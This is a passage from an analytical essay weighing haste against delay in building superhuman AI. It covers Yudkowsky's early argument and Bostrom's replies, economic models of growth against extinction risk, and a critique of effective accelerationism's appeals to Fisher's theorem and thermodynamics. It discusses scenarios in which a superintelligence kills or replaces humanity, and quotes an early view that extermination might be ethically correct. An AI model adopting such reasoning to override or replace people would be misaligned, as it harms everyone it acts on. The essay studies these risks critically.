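Bostrom (1998) thought safeguards could reduce the danger, for example a clause allowing humans or their descendants to overrule the machine's other laws democratically. He also argued that even if we don't know what is valuable, as Yudkowsky held, protecting people is a "wise moral insurance policy", because human life might turn out to have great moral value. Supporting a few humans who refuse to upload would take little of the universe's resources, while wrongly failing to protect people would be irreversible and, Bostrom thought, hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did.

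The following February he made an offer, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply. The machine would start with respect for human rights as a value, think freely about morality, and be allowed to rewrite its own motives once it was intelligent enough. If there is an objective morality that moves any mind that discovers it, the machine would discover it and drop the starting value. If there isn't, people would still be protected. In theory, this does as well as a blank slate in the first case and better in the second. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with it as an outcome of the debate, but he worried that a conflict between the starting goals and the discovered ones could drive the AI insane. If he was right about the engineering, the offer could turn out worse than a blank slate. But by then the disagreement was about how to build a machine, and it no longer depended on the claim that nobody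 knows what is valuable.

### How Yudkowsky gave it up

By 14 September 2000 Yudkowsky had adopted something very like Bostrom's offer. He told the list he now believed that programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life", which he had not believed two years earlier.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, traces the change to a thought he had that year: some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky could easily have answered that if nothing is right, respecting Atkins's wishes isn't right either. But he kept thinking, and saw that people with such wishes had a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes.

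The thought was more damaging than he realised, because it threatens even the part of the argument that looked valid. The writer Joe Carlsmith, in *Against the Normative Realist's Wager*, imagines an angel who knows whether anything matters and offers you a deal. If something matters, she'll give you a hundred dollars. If nothing does, she'll burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. By the logic of step 2 you should accept, since the burning happens only where nothing matters. Carlsmith doubts that the choice is so easy. Nihilism is the view that there are no facts about what we should do, which is different from the view that such facts exist and require indifference. Zeros in the top row of the table would be correct if indifference were required, but under nihilism the row is blank, and people who don't want children to burn can fill it in with what they want.

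Building a superintelligence with no values except whatever morality it discovers closely resembles taking the angel's deal. The machine may do wonderful things if there is a morality to discover, but otherwise it has no reason to spare anyone. A defender could say that wants without justification shouldn't count in a decision. Carlsmith replies that this is a substantive assumption about how to decide, and that nihilists make choices without accepting it.

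Yudkowsky drew a much smaller conclusion at the time. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to design a benevolent AI, but according to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, his later account of this period, he still regarded the work as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". He dropped the idea of an open-source project but otherwise wanted to go just as fast as before, and to start coding as soon as the institute had the money. He blames this on changing his mind gradually. He admitted a 10% chance of having been wrong and then a 20% chance, which gave him time to find a new justification for the same plan at every stage.

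Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002, when he began to think of intelligence as a process that steers the future towards a narrow set of outcomes, which could be any outcomes. Looking back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have turned everything within its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and killed everyone for nothing. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, says he then had to admit that he wasn't ready to build anything.

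Yudkowsky remembers having assumed that AI couldn't be dangerous, but the list's archive partly contradicts him. In December 1998 he told the list that extermination "may be the ethically correct thing to do" and that he would defer to a superintelligence on the matter. He had imagined that AI might kill people, but had trouble imagining that this might be a mistake.

Yudkowsky concluded that we can't use clever arguments to dismiss the gaps in our model. If a blank spot on the map conceals a land mine, a good excuse for not knowing about it won't help anyone who steps there. He decided that only refusing to proceed until he knew the ground was safe could have saved him.

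As a general rule this is too strong. We act with gaps in our models all the time, and sometimes we can show that a gap makes no difference, as step 2 does for any state in which all acts are equally good. The rule also assumes that standing still is safe, which he had denied in 1998. He gives a narrower and better diagnosis in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Because he had a proof that he could ignore the case where life is meaningless, he didn't think he needed to define "meaning" or "intelligence" rigorously, and he didn't examine his assumption that intelligence brings morality with it.

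### What survives

Hardly anyone now defends the whole argument. Its remaining sympathisers seem to be occasional forum readers. One, who asked *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now?*, found the old reasoning "very logical" but added that the singularity is an extreme existential threat.

Philosophers still defend claims related to step 2. *Can Pascal's Wager Save Morality from Ockham's Razor?* develops Derek Parfit's argument about irreducibly normative truths, meaning truths about what we ought to do or believe that can't be restated as facts of any other kind. If there are such truths, one of them is that we ought to believe in them, and if there are none, there is nothing we ought to believe. So it might be true that we ought to believe in them, but it can't be true that we ought to disbelieve in them. Kahane's *If Nothing Matters* offers a more psychological wager.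 He thinks that people who really came to believe in nihilism would lose many of their concerns, which would be a terrible mistake if things do matter. If he is right about the psychology, Carlsmith is too quick to assume that nihilists would still care about the children.

O'Neill (2023), in *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics*, comes closest to Yudkowsky's starting point. She considers a sceptic who suspends judgement about whether there are any normative truths, and argues that a suitable wager would move this person to try to act on whatever reasons there might be. But the case for building a superintelligence also needs something like step 3, which these wagers don't provide.

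Bostrom has defended a milder version of the idea that we should build something able to find out what is valuable. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that something very precious may lie outside the range of human experience, and that this is a reason to pursue the means to "go there and find out". He had made a similar argument to the list in 1998, saying that humanity would be wise to put itself in a better position to work out what to do next, ultimately by building superintelligence. He hoped this would come after harder thinking about what could go wrong.

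That seems right, but it isn't a reason to hurry. If we don't know what is valuable, we have a reason to want a wiser mind eventually, and a reason not to destroy anything in the meantime that might turn out to be valuable, especially the people already alive. Building that mind sooner would be better only if waiting put the whole project at risk, which was always Yudkowsky's real reason for haste.

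## Is delay more dangerous than haste?

In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list how dangerous he thought the wait would be. He put humanity's chance of surviving at 30% at most. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself past human level, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would realistically come before 2015. His most optimistic date for his own AI project to succeed was 2006, but he thought the war could start as early as 2003.

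Den Otter wanted to delay unpredictable superhuman minds, almost regardless of the consequences, until he could become one himself. He said he would rather have no Singularity than live at the mercy of posthuman gods. To survive the wait, he proposed leaving Earth for a spacecraft or a Mars base that could support its crew for about ten years.

Yudkowsky replied that no space colony could support itself without nanotechnology. He also argued that if AI-based Powers were hostile, human-based ones almost certainly would be too. In that case, only the first person to transcend would survive as a Power, everyone would sabotage everyone else, and den Otter's chance of winning would be at most one in a hundred. Yudkowsky considered a Power a better risk than a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines, because only a Power might be benevolent. He concluded that den Otter should want an AI Power as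 fast as possible, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

They resumed the argument in July. Yudkowsky now expected nanotechnology to become possible in 2015, superhuman AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, so den Otter would have to hold off both war and AI for decades. The next day den Otter admitted that both courses were extremely risky, but pointed out that on Yudkowsky's dates the world would have to survive five years of nanotechnology before AI arrived anyway. He also thought nanotechnology left some room for error, because people could hide from it, flee into space or even fight it, whereas they could do none of these things against a superhuman AI.

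On 25 July Yudkowsky roughly estimated the chance that a given person could be among the first six to upload at one in a billion, or 1% if he was extremely optimistic. He put the chance that AIs would be benevolent at 10% if he was extremely pessimistic. He wrote, "Therefore it's 10 times better to concentrate on AI." Comparing an optimistic figure for the rival plan with a pessimistic one for your own is a good way to argue when you're unsure of both. But he gave no support for the 10%, and Paul Hughes, another list member, asked him why superhuman AIs were likely to be benevolent at all. The comparison also leaves out the option Freeman had recommended in 1996, to build the same thing later with better odds.

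The nanotechnology never arrived. In an essay he last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would come "no later than 2010", and Ben Garfinkel counts this as a failed prediction in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). The 2015 date that Yudkowsky gave the list in July 1999 has passed too. The weapons he feared don't exist, which is better evidence against his forecast than humanity's survival, since nobody would be around to record the alternative. Garfinkel stresses that he was deliberately collecting bad forecasts and that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made this one. Still, Yudkowsky had said that the odds of hostile AI hardly mattered, so his case for haste depended almost entirely on his forecast of the danger from nanotechnology.

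### How much does preparation have to achieve?

Yudkowsky's "almost regardless" is a claim that we can check with the inequality from the first section, now written with *a* for the chance that a transition started now goes well and *s* for the chance of surviving a delay. The preparation gain is still *g*. Haste is worth *a* and delay is worth *s*(*a* + *g*), so delay wins when

*g* > *a*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

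If the delay carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, *s* is 0.98. If the transition is probably doomed, with *a* at 0.1, preparation has to raise the chance of success by about 0.2 percentage points to justify the wait. If the transition will probably go well, with *a* at 0.9, preparation has to raise it by about 1.8 points. Someone who doesn't know which estimate is right still knows that the required gain is between those two figures.

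If preparation achieves nothing, *g* is 0 and haste wins for every *a* above zero. If preparation adds five percentage points, *a* can be at most 0.95, and delay wins for every possible *a* because the required gain is never much above two points. Not knowing *a* therefore does little to settle whether to delay. Den Otter and Yudkowsky could have disagreed about that without estimating how likely the Powers were to be benevolent, because they had different beliefs about what would happen during a delay.

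Dividing both sides by *a* shows that delay is better when *g*/*a* is greater than (1 − *s*)/*s*. Preparation therefore has to raise the chance of success by a proportion greater than the odds of dying during the wait. At *s* = 0.98, it has to raise the chance by about 2% of its original value.

If Yudkowsky's 30% is the chance of surviving the wait, preparation would have to more than triple the chance of success to justify the delay, for example from his pessimistic 10% to over 33%. If the chance of success without preparation was already above 30%, no amount of preparation would be enough. He was right that haste is better almost regardless of how likely AI is to be hostile, provided that waiting is as deadly as he thought.

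A supporter of speed can reply that if the transition is unknowable, nobody can prepare for it. Then *g* is 0, and even a tiny background risk is a reason to hurry. This is probably the best version of the speed argument, because it doesn't claim to know whether the transition will go well. But not knowing whether preparation helps is different from knowing that it doesn't. Someone who thinks a delay has a one-in-ten chance of adding five points, and would otherwise make no difference, has an expected gain of half a point. With a 2% background risk, that is enough to favour delay whenever *a* is below about 0.245. To justify setting *g* to 0, the supporter of speed has to argue either that preparation is useless or that it is as likely to backfire as to help. The second is possible, for instance if a delay lets more careless developers take the lead, but it is another claim about what happens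 during the delay. People who can't settle on an expected gain need a different decision rule, which a later section discusses.

### The cost of starting late

The model gives a good outcome the same value whenever it comes. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered how much is lost if it comes late. He estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars, that each could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Every century of delay in colonising the supercluster would then lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ a second. If we count only biological humans, at ten billion to a star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

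Bostrom argued that this apparently overwhelming case for speed favours safety instead. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades. A delay therefore wastes a tiny part of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years. By the same reckoning, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in a hundred million.

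For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, then, the model can safely leave out the cost of starting late. (Bostrom says the balance shifts towards speed for those who care mainly about people now alive, many of whom would die waiting.) But Bostrom's advice to minimise existential risk favours haste if waiting adds more risk than preparation removes.

### Growth against extinction

Economists have built more detailed models of the trade-off between growth and risk. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. In an example that The Digital Speaker's *AI* summarises, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. After forty years, incomes are about fifty times higher, and the chance that the catastrophe has happened is one in three. Jones's model suggests that people might accept this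 trade-off.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. Markus' Academy (2025), in notes on a lecture by Jones, describes a version of his model with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of income is worth the same amount. Growiec and Prettner (2025) vary that assumption in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their model, a benevolent planner who discounts the future at 3% a year chooses between a world without transformative AI, where the economy grows at 1.75% a year, and one in which AI takes over economic decisions. In the second world, growth rises to 30% a year unless the AI is misaligned, in which case it kills everyone at once.

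With logarithmic utility, this planner accepts up to a 45% chance of extinction. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, and it is 1 in the logarithmic case. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic, and at that value the planner accepts only a 0.28% chance. At 2, the limit is about 0.001%. The limit drops so sharply because utility has a ceiling when the coefficient is above 1. At 1.5, the slow-growing world is already worth 99.7% as much as the world with perfectly safe AI, so the planner has very little to gain by taking the risk.

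Pethokoukis (2025), in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, complains that such conclusions depend on assumptions nobody can prove. This is fair criticism of any exact limit, since a modest change in one coefficient moves the limit from 45% to 0.001%. The general warning is harder to dismiss. Growiec and Prettner note that technology leaders often put the risk at 10% or more, far above the limit for any coefficient they consider realistic.

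But both models are about whether to have the AI, and only indirectly about when. A planner who rejects a 5% risk today might accept the same technology in thirty years if preparation had brought the risk down to 0.1%. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's model to include a pause before deployment. In August 2025 he reported a mistake in his code, and in the corrected version some pause is optimal for at least some settings.

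Models like these also tend to assume that a society is safe if it stops advancing its technology. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops this assumption by separating two kinds of danger. State risk comes from the technology a society already has, such as nuclear weapons, and accumulates for as long as the society stays at that level of technology. Transition risk comes from developing something new.

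Under state risk alone, speeding up never lowers the chance of survival. Total danger is the sum of each year's risk, and a society that moves faster spends fewer years at each dangerous level. A society that stays at a dangerous level forever will eventually be destroyed. The young Yudkowsky had argued similarly that civilisation would keep changing until it created superintelligence or wiped itself out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so with good policy the risk should rise at first and then fall as people get richer. In their simulation, the annual risk today is 0.1% and civilisation has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

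Transition risk is less favourable to speed. Progress can be pictured as a series of dangerous experiments. If each is equally dangerous however quickly they follow one another, hurrying doesn't change the total risk. In this case *g* is 0, and any state risk at all makes haste safer overall. If doubling the pace more than doubles the danger per year, *g* is positive and going slower makes the experiments safer. Good safety policy can make acceleration less dangerous in this model, partly because one safety measure may cover many experiments at once, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula exaggerates this advantage.

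They also warn that their main result applies only if everything speeds up equally, including whatever makes people safer. In one of their examples, dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Accelerating AI while leaving alignment research to proceed at its own pace is closer to this example than to the main result. The hopeful argument about wealth also depends on governments choosing sensible policies. In a forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that states build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, and would do so however rich they were.

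The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026) adds that if danger rises faster than the pace of experiment, the safest rate can be finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but temporarily delaying one technology is a very different proposal. The subtitle of *AI acceleration*, an issue of Pethokoukis's newsletter Faster, Please! that discusses the 2024 version, calls acceleration "the solution to AI risk", which is a stronger claim than the model supports.

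### How dangerous is the wait?

Natural disasters contribute almost nothing to the background risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the long-run record of catastrophes and the survival of other mammals, that natural causes have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. War and engineered diseases are much more dangerous. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 5% chance of human extinction, or something close to it, by 2100, with about three percentage points from AI and two from everything else. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of about one in six, with ten points from AI and nearly seven from other causes.

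If we spread each estimate evenly over its period, we can work out what a ten-year delay would have to achieve. The last column assumes that a transition now has a 50% chance of going well.

| Source of the estimate | Risk during a ten-year delay | Chance of success needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes only | about 0.001% | 50.0006% |
| Metaculus, without AI | about 0.3% | 50.1% |
| Ord, without AI | just under 1% | just under 50.5% |
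| Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation | about 1.1% | 50.6% |

None of these figures deserves much confidence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their 0.1% a year to match an often-quoted number from the economist Nicholas Stern, and it covers every danger of human origin. Forecasters on Metaculus know they won't collect points if everyone dies, which probably makes them too optimistic. According to figures that Pethokoukis quotes, causes other than AI accounted for only about one percentage point of their forecast in February 2025, so that share doubled in thirteen months. But even if the true risk is five times the highest figure in the table, a decade of preparation would only have to raise the chance of success from 50% to about 53% to justify the delay. Haste is the better choice only if the decade is much more dangerous than anyone in the table expects, or if ten years of preparation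 would achieve almost nothing.

The background risk also depends on AI itself. Pethokoukis objects that Growiec and Prettner are too dismissive of pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change, which AI might help solve. Growiec and Prettner agree that AI could reduce such dangers by designing vaccines, enforcing nuclear disarmament or helping people settle other planets. But they say it could also design deadly pathogens or make nuclear escalation more likely, and they don't think anyone can tell in advance which effect would be larger. AI that falls short of superhuman ability could do some of these things during a delay, so the risk of waiting depends partly on whether the delay stops all AI progress or only the last and most dangerous steps.

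What happens after the transition matters too. The model has so far treated a good transition as the end of background risk. Let *r* be the share of that risk that remains afterwards. Over the period of the delay, haste is then worth *a*(1 − *r*(1 − *s*)), and delay wins when

*g* > *a*(1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)/*s*.

If superhuman AI removes half of the background risk, preparation has to achieve only half as much as before to justify waiting. If it removes none, any gain from preparation makes waiting better. If it makes wars and plagues more likely, *r* is above 1, and waiting is better even if people waste the time. So anyone who wants to hurry because of the background risk has to predict that superhuman machines would reduce it, at least if the transition goes well. That may be reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can know what such machines would do.

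## How do effective accelerationists get from unpredictability to speed?

Effective accelerationists worry more about people trying to control the wait for superhuman machines than about what might happen during it. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, described the attitude he opposes in a July 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. If he put a water bottle on the edge of a table, he said, you wouldn't know what would happen to it, and you'd want to do something to end the uncertainty. He thinks people who fear AI feel the same way about the future, and would give up rewards that nobody can estimate in order to feel in control. But moving the bottle would be sensible, so the example gives his view little support without a reason to think the future is different.

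### Late nights on Twitter

The movement grew out of live group conversations on Twitter, which its founders described to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in March 2023, in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. Verdon, bayeslord and a few others would talk at three or four in the morning to an audience of five or ten. They liked to mock effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of effort into AI safety. A user called Zesty coined "e/acc" as a play on EA's name. Verdon stayed pseudonymous until Forbes identified him in December 2023.

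The founders also feared a world government. Bayeslord had read a 2019 paper by Bostrom on the fragility of civilisation, and took it to recommend one with predictive policing and total surveillance. As EA gained money and influence, he began to think something like that might happen.

The other half of the name comes from accelerationism, particularly from Nick Land, an English philosopher who describes capitalism as an autonomous force remaking society. Verdon and bayeslord credit him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Verdon also uses Land's word "hyperstition" for a belief that helps make itself true. Land's own vision is much less cheerful, with machine intelligence leading to the disintegration of the human species. Xenogothic, a blogger from the older accelerationist scene, calls e/acc "a centrist accelerationism" in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023). Garry Tan,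 who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, had told him that e/acc was nonpartisan and had technological optimism at its core.

The link with the Extropians is mostly one of spirit. Giulio Prisco, who joined them in the 1990s, writes in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that e/acc gives him "similar vibes". He thinks it is about everything they used to discuss on their mailing lists, including nanotechnology, mind uploading and space, and he likes its libertarian slant. But the Extropians wanted to improve human beings, whereas Verdon and bayeslord have "no particular allegiance" to biological life. Verdon called his company Extropic, but the Extropians took their name from the opposite of entropy, and e/acc's founders think the universe favours whatever produces more entropy.

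### From physics to free markets

Verdon and bayeslord begin their argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022) with thermodynamics. They argue that matter exposed to a flow of energy rearranges itself to capture more of that energy and to preserve and copy its own arrangement. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing free energy (energy available to do work) and converting it to entropy. They describe life as one result of this process, evolution as a special case of it, and intelligence as a faster version that helps living things find resources.

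Effective accelerationists then extend the argument from organisms to economies. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" made up of many agents. They argue that capitalism makes these meta-organisms compete, and usually sends resources to those most useful to civilisation as a whole. They therefore consider the market itself intelligent, and one of their goals is to speed it up.

Verdon and bayeslord then claim that nobody can steer such a system from above. They argue that even total surveillance wouldn't be enough, because the planners' models would still be too crude. They add that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and that anyone who corrupts the top controls everything beneath it. They would rather preserve variance, meaning differences between competitors, because selection depends on it. When a new technology appears, they'd leave the market to find its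 uses. They ask for faith in this process of adaptation and want it to reach its limit, the "technocapital singularity", sooner.

These steps contain two separate arguments, and only the first starts from ignorance. It holds that nobody can foresee which ideas will work, so society should let people try many of them. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for this, arguing that people discover things through competition that no planner could have known in advance. The second argument is that we can tell from physics where history is going, so we should help it along. A person could accept Hayek's argument without knowing any physics, or believe the physics and still favour a planned economy.

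### Can competition cope with what nobody can foresee?

Hayek's argument is often a good one. Verdon's example in the conversation with Andreessen is COVID. China made one bet for the whole country, while American states tried different policies and, he says, converged on a good compromise much faster. States could watch each other's mistakes and reverse their own. (The virus did cross state lines, so the experiments weren't entirely separate.)

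Hayek's reasoning supports variety more directly than speed. It favours many small experiments, even slow ones, over a rush into one very large one. Limits on a chaotic system can still work, just as a forester who can't predict where the next fire will start can still cut firebreaks. Bayeslord allowed that planning for tomorrow or next week might be all right, and found it laughable only over thousands or millions of years. The open letter of March 2023, the best-known proposal that e/acc opposed, asked for a pause of at least six months.

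The founders have a stronger practical objection. Hsu argued on Manifold that stopping AI development would require a world government, because any country that carried on would win. Verdon replied that so much central power would attract the people who most want power, and that he could "pretty much guarantee" they'd abuse it. This is a serious objection to a strict global ban, but a much weaker one to a safety test or a limit on the largest training runs. Verdon is also confidently forecasting the effects of a policy, although he thinks such effects are too complicated to forecast.

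### What Fisher proved

Verdon gives variance a mathematical foundation, a theorem that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A simple version concerns types that breed true. Let *w* be the factor by which a type multiplies in each generation, which is its fitness, and let *w̄* be the average across the population. If each type's fitness stays fixed, selection changes the average by

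Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*) / *w̄*,

where Var(*w*) is the variance in fitness. Suppose half the firms in an industry grow by 20% a year and the other half, initially just as large, shrink by 20%. The average factor is 1 and the variance is 0.04. After a year the growing firms have 60% of the business, and the average factor has risen to 1.04. If the two halves grow and shrink by 40% instead, it rises to 1.16. Doubling the spread has quadrupled the improvement, which is just the sort of effect Verdon has in mind.

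Fisher's actual theorem is narrower. *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* (2013) gives a modern version, in which the part of the increase in average fitness that comes solely from natural selection changing gene frequencies equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. (In a model with separate generations, one divides this variance by average fitness, as above.) Additive variance is the portion of the variance that comes from adding up the effects of individual genes. Differences due to luck don't count, because offspring don't inherit them. Likewise, when a company succeeds by being in the right place at the right time, there is no method for others to copy.

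Fisher's result covers only "the part of the increase" that occurs when the environment is held constant. *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009) explains that he left out how a changing environment alters what each gene does for its carrier. In *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), the biologist Steven Frank says that almost everyone misread the result as a law about the long-term path of populations, which Fisher never intended. Such a law would be false, since average fitness can fall.

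*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies the same mathematics to AI systems that design their successors. In its model, average fitness is guaranteed to rise only if mutation rates are very low. Without any mutation, it rises to the highest fitness already present in the original population and then stops, because selection has used up the variance it depends on. New designs have to come from something other than selection, and faster competition doesn't necessarily supply them. Verdon said in the July 2026 interview that AI is heading for a "local optimum" because people can build only so many nuclear reactors to power today's chips. If he's right, fierce competition has put a huge amount of money into one kind of machine.

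Something can also be fit to survive competition without being valuable. Verdon complains that people who try to maximise pleasure end up with slot machines and TikTok, but both thrived in competitive markets.

### When one failure ends every experiment

Selection improves a population by removing its failures, so some members must survive. In an extreme case of the formula, half the population doubles and the other half dies out, which raises the average growth factor from 1 to 2 in a single generation. That gain is lost if the half that dies out also kills the other half.

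If one developer's mistake could kill everyone, that mistake would change the fitness of every other type at once. In Fisher's terms, that is a change in the environment, which he held constant. So Verdon can't use Fisher's theorem to show that more variance would make us safer from the disaster that worries his opponents.

Hsu put a version of this objection to Verdon, suggesting that people worried about AI would happily accept variance if they could keep the risk of a terrible outcome for humans as low as possible. Verdon answered, "you can't make that trade", because removing variance also removes the extreme events that disruptive innovation comes from.

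He has a point about extreme successes, so suppose they are common enough that the value of the best result grows with the square root of the number of experiments, as is typical of some distributions with very fat tails. Suppose also that each experiment has an independent 1% chance of destroying everything, and that this outcome has a value of zero.

| Number of experiments | Value of the best result, if everyone survives | Chance that everyone survives | Expected value |
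|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 90% | 2.9 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 61% | 4.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.004% | 0.001 |

Running more experiments helps up to about 50, after which adding more quickly makes things much worse. If each experiment carries a 0.1% risk of a shared catastrophe, the best number is about 500. Fatter tails also raise the best number, but it stays below roughly one divided by the risk per experiment as long as the average result is finite. Without knowing the risk, nobody can know how many experiments to run. Verdon's preference for as much variance as possible is right only if the chance of a shared catastrophe is close to zero, which he can't infer from ignorance.

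People do sometimes make the trade he rules out. A startup's investors can lose only what they put in, because limited liability protects the rest of their property. San Francisco, which Verdon holds up as a model of high variance, depends on this limit on losses. He similarly says that people who stay out of the stock market keep their money safe but don't grow it, while those who take "calculated risks" do. But investors can calculate risks from a long record of prices and spread their money across many companies, and nobody can do either with planets.

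### Does physics favour intelligence?

The argument from physics avoids some of these problems by dropping the premise that the future is unknowable. Verdon told Hsu that progress is "tied to the arrow of time" and inevitable. He added almost immediately that "we don't even know all the beautiful things" still to come, though he seems to assume that they will be beautiful.

He could say that thermodynamics always works this way. A physicist can't follow every molecule of a gas but knows that the gas will spread through the room. We can know the general direction without knowing the details, so e/acc's position isn't simply contradictory. But we need to know something more specific than the direction, just as a person in that room needs to know whether the gas is safe to breathe.

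The physics is also weaker than the founders suggest. They rely on the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation". *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) explains that when an outside source of energy drives a fluctuating system, the most likely and lasting states tend to be those the system reached by absorbing exceptional amounts of work and then releasing it as heat. For example, a vibrating force might shake particles into a pattern suited to that vibration.

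The underlying formula compares a process with the same process run backwards. If *γ* is a path from one state to another with the same energy, and *γ*\* is its reverse, then

probability of *γ* / probability of *γ*\* = exp(Δ*Q* / *kT*).

Here Δ*Q* is the heat released, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. The phrase "exponentially favors" comes from this formula, in which a path that releases 10 *kT* of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

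But the founders need a comparison between different futures, and the formula doesn't provide one. A match is vastly more likely to burn than ash and smoke are to turn back into a match, but that doesn't tell you whether a match in a box will burn today or lie there for thirty years. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) makes the same point by quoting England's own warning that a favoured path need not be "kinetically favored over completely different routes". The paper also calls the concept "still somewhat controversial". England's stronger conclusion, that the most likely outcome is the one that dissipates the most work, requires the extra assumption that the states in question are equally easy to reach, according to *Stochastic energetics and thermodynamics at small scales* (2019).

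England also derived a limit on how fast something can copy itself. As *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) explains, releasing more heat raises the maximum growth rate, while greater durability and organisation lower it. This is only a maximum, and most things grow well below it. The limit also fits awkwardly with Verdon's hopes for a civilisation that is durable, highly organised and fast-growing.

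England's group was fairly cautious. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) presents a general hypothesis that still needs test cases, and notes that the most striking examples of adaptation come from living things that copy themselves. The work may help explain how ordered structures can form without a designer. It doesn't establish that physics favours minds over fires, or that whatever replaces us will be intelligent.

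Thermodynamics would not favour an early date either. You can use it to work out that a match would release energy if it burned, but not when to strike it. If greater intelligence were inevitable, it would still be inevitable after a ten-year delay.

### Is what the universe favours good?

Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". A reader replied under the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. The doctor spends the appointment explaining how nitrogen cycles through the soil. That explanation might be correct, but it wouldn't be a reason to let her die.

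One of the founders' answers is to compare a concern for specifically human minds to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. But that belief was a mistake about where the planets are. People who want their children to live aren't making a claim about astronomy, so correcting the mistake gave them no reason to stop caring about their families.

In 2026 Verdon offered a more developed theory. He told Hsu that pleasure and pain are noisy signals of how likely we are to persist, so we should aim at persistence directly and measure progress by the free energy that civilisation captures. This theory can't explain why an anaesthetic is worth having even when it doesn't make the patient more likely to survive the operation, though he may well be right that pain evolved as a warning.

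Energy use is also a strange measure for someone whose company is developing more efficient chips. Verdon points out that a brilliant human brain runs on about 20 watts, and he hopes the chips will deliver 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. By energy use alone, doing the same thinking on his chips would be a step backwards, because it would use less energy. He gets round this by multiplying civilisation's power supply by its intelligence per watt, and calls the resulting total of intelligence "the ultimate good". That is a value he has chosen, and he can't derive it from a physical measurement.

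Verdon does not want humans to disappear. He hopes for a "symbiotic outcome", expects AI to help people live longer and become more intelligent, and says today's systems have little interest in their own survival. Both founders say they support work on alignment, according to The New Atlantis, and bayeslord calls it valuable "reliability engineering". But when Hsu brought up people who would veto any future without humans, Verdon answered that every bit of information is fighting to persist and that the choice is to "accelerate or die". That is advice about how to win a contest, and it doesn't help anyone decide whether the contest is worth having. Humans who follow it might still lose to the machines they hurried to build.

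Many people would think it a disaster if machines that felt nothing replaced all conscious life, however clever the machines were. The founders, Verdon and bayeslord, reply that there is no need to worry, because such "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. They suggest that consciousness emerges naturally once intelligence passes a certain scale.

Evolution produced conscious animals, which is some evidence that consciousness was useful, or at least came along with something useful. It isn't much evidence about machines that engineers build in other ways. The founders' own view of companies and markets also provides a counterexample. They think these are intelligent organisms that outgrow the individuals inside them, but few people believe that a company feels anything.

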